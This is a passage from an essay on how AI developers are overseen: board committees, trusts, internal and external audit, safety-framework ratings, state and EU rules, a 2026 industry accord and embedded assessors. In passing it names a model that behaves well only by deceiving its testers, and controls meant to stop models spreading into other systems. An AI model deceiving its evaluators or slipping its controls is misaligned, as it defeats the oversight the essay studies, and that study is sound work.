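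The point about motivation is reasonable, but giving overseers shares is a poor solution because it rewards them for attending to the share price. The auditors in Gujarat became more accurate under rules that included checks on their work and, later, pay for accuracy. A trust could ask outside experts to review its work each year and publish their findings. Reputation also provides some motivation. Anthropic appointed Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, as a trustee in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). If the company caused a disaster, people would ask what he had done to prevent it.

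Trustees can also hire people who have the knowledge they lack. Anthropic paid the trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026, and the fees of five trustees would come to only about $1.5 million over that time, so the trust may be able to afford technical staff. It could recruit the researcher with 10,000 unvested shares, who would know which questions to ask. Replacing her shares with $970,000 in cash would be expensive, but it would mean that she neither lost money by moving nor kept a stake in the company.

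### When safety threatens the company's survival

Executives can describe almost any long delay as a threat to the company's survival, so overseers should first check whether it is one. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and expected about $79.4 billion from its share offering, according to Hindustan Times. Together, those sums were about three times the $69.8 billion it owed within a year under its purchase and lease commitments. It would also keep earning money from its existing models during a delay, so holding back one model for a few months would be unlikely to ruin it.

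A pause of several years might leave Anthropic unable to pay for its commitments. These total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, while its revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter. Its leaders are relying on rapid growth to pay for them. Overseers should therefore treat very large purchases of computing power as safety decisions, because each one makes a later pause harder to afford.

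When a company's survival is really at risk, its overseers' duties depend on which company it is. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety questions, which could in principle require them to let the company fail, as Helen Toner argued in 2023. Anthropic's directors must balance the public's interests against the stockholders', and the law does not specify how much weight to give each. Anthropic has warned investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the public's benefit, according to NDTV Profit, but letting the company fail would be much harder. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted by Head Topics, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

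Closing a company might not protect anyone if its researchers and models went to a less careful developer. Directors who want closure to be a real option need a plan for it, including who would keep the models secure and who would pay them. If directors have no plan, executives can win almost any dispute by arguing that the company will collapse.

### When conviction counts as a conflict

Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and calls these figures subjective. A director who believes this will accept delays that others find excessive, but a belief about risk is not a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense. Christiano gains nothing if he is right, and OpenAI appointed him to judge this risk. Directors who think the risk is tiny also have a conviction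 about it, so if only the worried directors had to withdraw, the board would become less cautious without having examined any evidence.

An overseer's convictions are more like a conflict of interest when the overseer also feels loyal to a movement. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* linked some of the directors who dismissed Altman, and at least two of Anthropic's trustees at the time, to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. It described Anthropic's leaders as close to the movement too. The same beliefs could therefore have made OpenAI's directors quicker to distrust their chief executive and Anthropic's trustees slower to doubt theirs.

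Before its members see a model's test results, a board could ask each of them to write down which results would make them vote for release and which would make them vote against it. This would expose directors who always want to release and directors who never do, because neither could name a result that would change their vote.

Joining a company may also make an overseer less willing to criticise it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* argued that AI companies had captured much of the AI safety community and that his association with OpenAI committed him not to discuss these companies honestly. Yet Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano's statement listed OpenAI among the companies not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

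Overseers can probably criticise a company most easily on the day they arrive, before they have colleagues to offend or confidential discussions to protect. The silence of Christiano's committee after the October dismissals could mean that the company has captured it, or its members may be pressing executives in private. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, but outsiders can see little of what his committee does.

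## Standards, laws and outside ratings of internal oversight

People outside an AI developer rarely see its overseers at work. Researchers and governments have therefore tried to specify which overseers a developer should have, what they should do and who should check them. Some of their ideas are still proposals, while others are voluntary commitments or law. The newest commitments have deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027.

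### The case for internal audit

Schuett argues that every developer of the most advanced models should have an internal audit unit, the third line in the three lines model. Directors already hear about risk from executives, and an internal auditor would tell them how far to trust those reports. For instance, if the head of safety reports that a model is too weak to help a bioterrorist, the auditor might add that the testers stopped after a few simple prompts.

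Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's tests may mislead its board, and suggests what auditors could do about each:

- Staff may never have tested for a particular ability. Auditors can examine how staff choose their tests and find out what other developers test for.
- A laboratory result may not hold in the real world. Auditors can try to predict later results from early ones, which would help directors judge how much weight to give the tests.
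- The people who build a model often test it during training, and they may play down a worrying result because they want to release it. Auditors can join the discussions of results and challenge biased readings.
- A model may one day behave well only because it is deceiving its testers. Auditors with enough technical skill can test how capable of this it is.

Examining the choice of tests would fill a gap left by back-checks like those in Gujarat, which cannot reveal a missing test.

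Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. A pause is so expensive that staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Even then, the paperwork might look fine, so Schuett would have auditors attend meetings and interview people as well as read documents. He would also make the auditors a contact point for whistleblowers, who could then reach someone outside management without revealing secrets outside the company.

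Studies of other industries link internal audit to better financial performance, stronger controls and less fraud. These are only associations, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. When Schuett wrote, he knew of no leading AI developer with an internal audit unit, so he could not offer evidence from one.

He concedes that auditors would delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that took weeks or months more to fix. He adds that delay can be in a company's own interest, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But the commercial case for waiting would be weaker for a model that helped an attacker, because most of the damage might fall on people outside the company.

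Schuett also accepts that executives find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, and he wants outside auditors to complement internal ones. The shortage of suitable people may be harder to solve. Few candidates know both AI and internal audit, and there is no established method for auditing a frontier developer. An auditor who cannot follow a technical argument will probably only confirm that staff filled in the right forms. A company that mainly wants to show that it has auditors might accept that.

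### A safety committee required by law

Auditors need directors who understand their reports. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose that state corporate law require AI start-ups to have a board committee on AI safety, made up of three independent directors who are experts in the field.

Fan and Nguyen model their proposed safety committee on the audit, pay and nominations committees of American listed companies. An audit committee oversees the accounts, includes a financial expert and handles complaints about accounting. The safety committee would recommend a compliance framework to the board, require periodic audits and consult experts inside and outside the company. Fan and Nguyen acknowledge that this would cost money that start-ups need for building models, but consider the danger serious enough to justify the expense.

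The requirement for expertise is the best part of the proposal, and it fits the evidence on outside directors and bank risk committees. A committee of three independent directors might add little oversight if none of them could understand a safety evaluation.

Recruiting them would be awkward, however. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, which represents investors, could publish a list of willing candidates on its website. A public body would be a better choice, because the candidates are supposed to restrain the companies that those investors fund. Many experts from AI labs would also have to sell shares before they counted as disinterested.

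The proposed committee could recommend rules and demand audits, but Fan and Nguyen do not give it the right to stop a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) already has that right.

The proposed rule is also limited to start-ups, so it would now not cover most of the leading developers. Anthropic and xAI's parent, SpaceX, have sold shares to the public since the proposal was made, and Google and Meta stopped being start-ups long ago. Corporate law differs from state to state, so a company that disliked the rule could try to reincorporate somewhere without it.

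### From expert opinion to scores

In 2023 Schuett and several colleagues sent a survey to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, including those on internal audit and a board risk committee. About 98% agreed that companies should commission outside audits of their models.

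That level of agreement is limited evidence, because the experts did not have to choose between practices or pay for any of them, and those who replied may have cared more about safety than those who did not. They also answered before OpenAI's directors tried and failed to remove their chief executive, which showed how a board's authority can fail in practice.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve companies' published safety policies on 65 criteria, each scored from 0% to 100%. Firm commitments scored higher than vague ones. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, took its criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking.

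Governance makes up a quarter of the total. Within it, decision-making counts for 25%; advice, audit, and oversight by the board or similar bodies for 20% each; culture for 10%; and transparency for 5%. The table gives the overall results and three of the governance criteria.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Board risk committee | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 34% | 49% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
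| **OpenAI** | 33% | 35% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| **G42** | 24% | 38% | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| **Meta** | 21% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| **Google DeepMind** | 20% | 12% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| **Microsoft** | 18% | 25% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| **Amazon** | 18% | 21% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| **xAI** | 16% | 16% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| **Nvidia** | 16% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Magic** | 11% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| **Naver** | 10% | 18% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
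| **Cohere** | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, two years after the experts had endorsed it. Eight scored zero on whether they had an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored highest on that criterion, with 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, although the raters could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them.

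A company that adopted the best governance provision for each criterion from among the twelve companies' policies would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues found a much smaller gap for risk analysis, where combining the best provisions would give a score of only 39%. They suggest that good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet, whereas banks and airlines developed risk committees and internal audit long ago. If so, most AI developers could improve their governance by adopting existing practices.

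The overall score is a poor guide to a company's board because the board committee criterion makes up only 10% of the governance score and 2.5% of the total. If Anthropic had scored 90% on it instead of 25%, its governance score would have been 6.5 points higher, but its overall score only 1.6 points higher. The separate criteria are more useful to investors or lawmakers who care about boards.

Companies can receive the same outside rating for very different oversight arrangements. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, both scored 90% for their board committees. OpenAI described a committee that could demand reports and a board that could reverse management's decisions. Naver earned its score by stating that the board or its risk committee makes the final decision.

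### What a rating of documents misses

Stelling and colleagues stress that they rated companies' documents rather than their conduct. Companies may do less or more than they write down. xAI promised to share its test results but then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. In 2025 Google DeepMind removed the names of its internal safety councils from its framework and lost points for it, but the councils may have gone on meeting as before.

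OpenAI's history gives a stronger reason for caution about ratings based on governing documents. A rater who read the company's documents in October 2023 would have seen that the board could dismiss the chief executive, but would have found nothing to suggest that the staff would side with Sam Altman when the board dismissed him a month later.

Ratings also go out of date. Anthropic's ratings are for the policy it adopted in May 2025. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, but found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. xAI, for instance, replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards.

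SaferAI had a conflict of interest as a rater because it had helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. It gave G42 the second-highest governance score. SaferAI disclosed the conflict and published a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check G42's marks, but it would have been better to have someone else score G42.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses companies' written policies along with other evidence, such as their safety research and reports on individual models. The edition that Stelling and colleagues discuss has 33 indicators in six areas. It ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, while their own rating puts Meta one point ahead. The two results are compatible because a company can do a lot of safety research while committing itself to very little. Neither research output nor written policies show whether directors can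 stop a release, so these rankings cannot replace evidence about particular decisions.

### European and state law

California's SB 53 gives written policies legal force. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the publicity would probably do more harm than the fine.

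SB 53 and the ratings also give companies opposite incentives. A developer that writes "we will" instead of "we may" gets a better score but risks penalties if it doesn't do what it said. The law would work better if it required some minimum governance content, so that a company could not reduce its legal risk by promising less.

The European Union has come closer to doing this. Schuett noted that the EU's AI Act had no rules on internal audit but that a later code of practice might. The European Commission published the code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the act, and they must send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Meta declined to sign when the code came out.

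The code's chapter on safety and security divides responsibility for the most serious risks into four jobs.

| Job | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| **Oversight** | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| **Ownership of the risk** | Executives who run the activities that create it, such as research or product development |
| **Support and monitoring** | At least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
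| **Assurance** | A head of internal audit or someone similar, with outside help where appropriate |

A company that assigns the jobs this way is presumed to have met this part of the code, but it may choose an equivalent arrangement. The code separates owning a risk from monitoring it more strictly than some developers have. Jared Kaplan was Anthropic's chief science officer when he became its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. If he were the only executive monitoring the risks of the research he led, Anthropic would not fit the code's standard arrangement.

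The code also covers budgets, which the developers' own policies mostly leave to executives. Signatories commit to giving the people who manage these risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. A company could easily dispute what counts as "appropriate", but a head of safety whose computing budget had been cut could at least point to a commitment the company had made to a regulator.

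Illinois law requires audits of AI developers. This may not be enough to make the audits accurate, since Gujarat's audits were also compulsory and became much more accurate only under new rules on who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI voluntarily promised outside audits when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

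The companies agreed to four layers of control. Reuters reported that on 3 December they met the administration's AI task force and the White House announced dates for each layer.

| Layer | Promise in September | Milestone announced in December |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls on models** | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, and keep them from entering other systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
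| **Internal team** | Make sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| **External auditor or evaluator** | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December |
| **Board committee** | Oversee the controls, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January to review compliance |

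The board committee may be the most useful layer, because it would hear directly from the people who check the controls. Boeing's directors had no such source when management told them the 737 MAX was safe. Under the Accord, an auditor who finds a serious weakness should be able to report it to the committee without going through the chief executive.

The Accord does not give the committee the right to block a release, though. Its members must see that problems are fixed, but a company could fix them after releasing the model. The committee's independence may also be fragile. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg could remove directors whose findings he disliked, unless the company gave them protection like that of its privacy committee.

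The new internal team resembles an internal audit unit but may not function as one. It has to ensure that the controls work and that problems are fixed, and the Accord does not require it to be independent of management. If the team designs the repairs, it will later have to judge its own work. A company could avoid this by leaving repairs to the safety team and having the internal team report directly to the board committee.

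Companies have to hire an auditor a month before they have to put minimum standards in place, which is an odd order because an auditor normally measures a company against existing standards. Hiring early would make sense if the auditor first criticised the draft standards, but the auditor would then have a stake in them, so a different firm should do the first full audit.

Four weeks is also a short time to find an auditor, so a company in a hurry is likely to pick a firm it already knows. The board's milestone is the weakest, since companies promised only to aim for a meeting, even though the board is the only body on the list with authority over the chief executive. One meeting in January would show that a committee exists, but the meeting's agenda, and whether the auditors attended without executives in the room, would be better evidence that the committee works.

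### Who counts as an independent auditor

The companies that signed the accord have not agreed on who may audit them. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The signatories are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves.

The Accord does not define the auditor's qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. In one of her examples, a firm helps design a company's controls and then audits them. In another, the auditor agrees to look at only a few risks, and customers mistake a clean report for approval of the whole system.

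Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties, explain their methods, state what they left out and submit to outside reviews of their work. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules on qualifications could bring her company business and keep out competitors. Her argument is still sound, but certification alone did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, so accreditation would have to come with checks on the results.

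The companies can argue that agreed standards for auditing AI models barely exist, and that a law written now might lock in poor ones. They have promised to adopt controls and audits whether or not the law requires them, and accept that it may make sense to write these steps into law later. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a post in which Zuckerberg called the agreement a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology.

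This is a fair argument against a detailed rulebook on how to test a model, but it doesn't justify leaving conflicts of interest undefined, because accountants and financial regulators have dealt with those for decades. A rule that no firm may audit controls it helped to design would not depend on any new science. Schuett supports voluntary adoption but does not think it is enough, since developers should not "grade their own homework". He expects regulation will eventually be necessary and might require developers to have internal audit, as in banking.

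### Assessors who work inside the company

An embedded assessor works inside a company for longer than most auditors, who visit, write a report and leave. Anthropic committed to this approach in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to match it. Anthropic's embedded researchers come from METR. OpenAI has had outside assessors in the company since November.

An embedded assessor's main advantage is being able to notice things as they happen. Suppose an ordinary auditor spends ten days at a company in every 90, and an incident lasts two and a half days, as the attack on Hugging Face did. If the incident could start at any time, the auditor has about a 14% chance (12.5 ÷ 90) of being there for any part of it. The auditor can read the logs afterwards, but that is too late to prevent the harm. An embedded assessor could raise the alarm at once, provided they can see the logs and know who has the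 authority to stop the model.

Assessors therefore need access, but companies have reasons to limit it, as with Anthropic's rule against sharing model architectures with METR. An assessor could give the directors a list of every request the company refused. The directors could then tell whether the assessor had looked for a problem and found none, or had been unable to look.

An assessor who cannot publish has little influence if the board ignores them. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated contained a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and every company scored 0% on that point. A company has good reasons to remove trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker from a report, but much less reason to change the assessor's conclusions. A workable contract would list in advance what the company may cut, require the published report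 to mark each cut, and leave the conclusions to the assessor.

If a developer chooses and pays its own assessor and can decline to renew the contract, the same problem arises as in Gujarat. The six signatories of the Accord could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the assessors. Random assignment would be difficult because so few organisations can do this work, but the assessors could rotate between companies every year or two.

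Rotating assessors would also reduce the risk of capture, which is greater for embedded assessors than for visiting ones. But each new assessor would have to learn how the company works, which could take months. Overlapping terms would preserve some of that knowledge.

Embedded assessors should report to the board as well as to the managers they work beside. The Accord already has a similar provision, under which each board committee is supposed to receive the reports of external auditors and evaluators. The natural recipients are the SSC at OpenAI and the board's safety and risk committee at Anthropic. Anthropic's trustees should get the same reports, because they have to judge whether the directors they elect respond well.

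Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue", in which a board receives so many separate reports that its members stop absorbing them while some risks remain uncovered. A developer could soon have a safety team, an internal team under the Accord, an external auditor and embedded assessors, all using different terms. Schuett recommends that they share a vocabulary, exchange findings and submit joint reports where possible. A joint report should still record disagreements. If the assessor thinks a model is dangerous and the safety team does not, the directors need to hear both views before they vote.

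Critics fear that embedded assessors will give the companies credibility without changing their decisions. For example, an assessor can do little about a design that staff are not allowed to discuss with them. OpenAI and Anthropic can answer that they admitted assessors before any law required it, and that a leaked architecture could help a careless competitor or a hostile government. The risk of a leak is a good reason to limit how many people see the designs, but a company could still let one assessor examine them on its premises and report the conclusions to the board.
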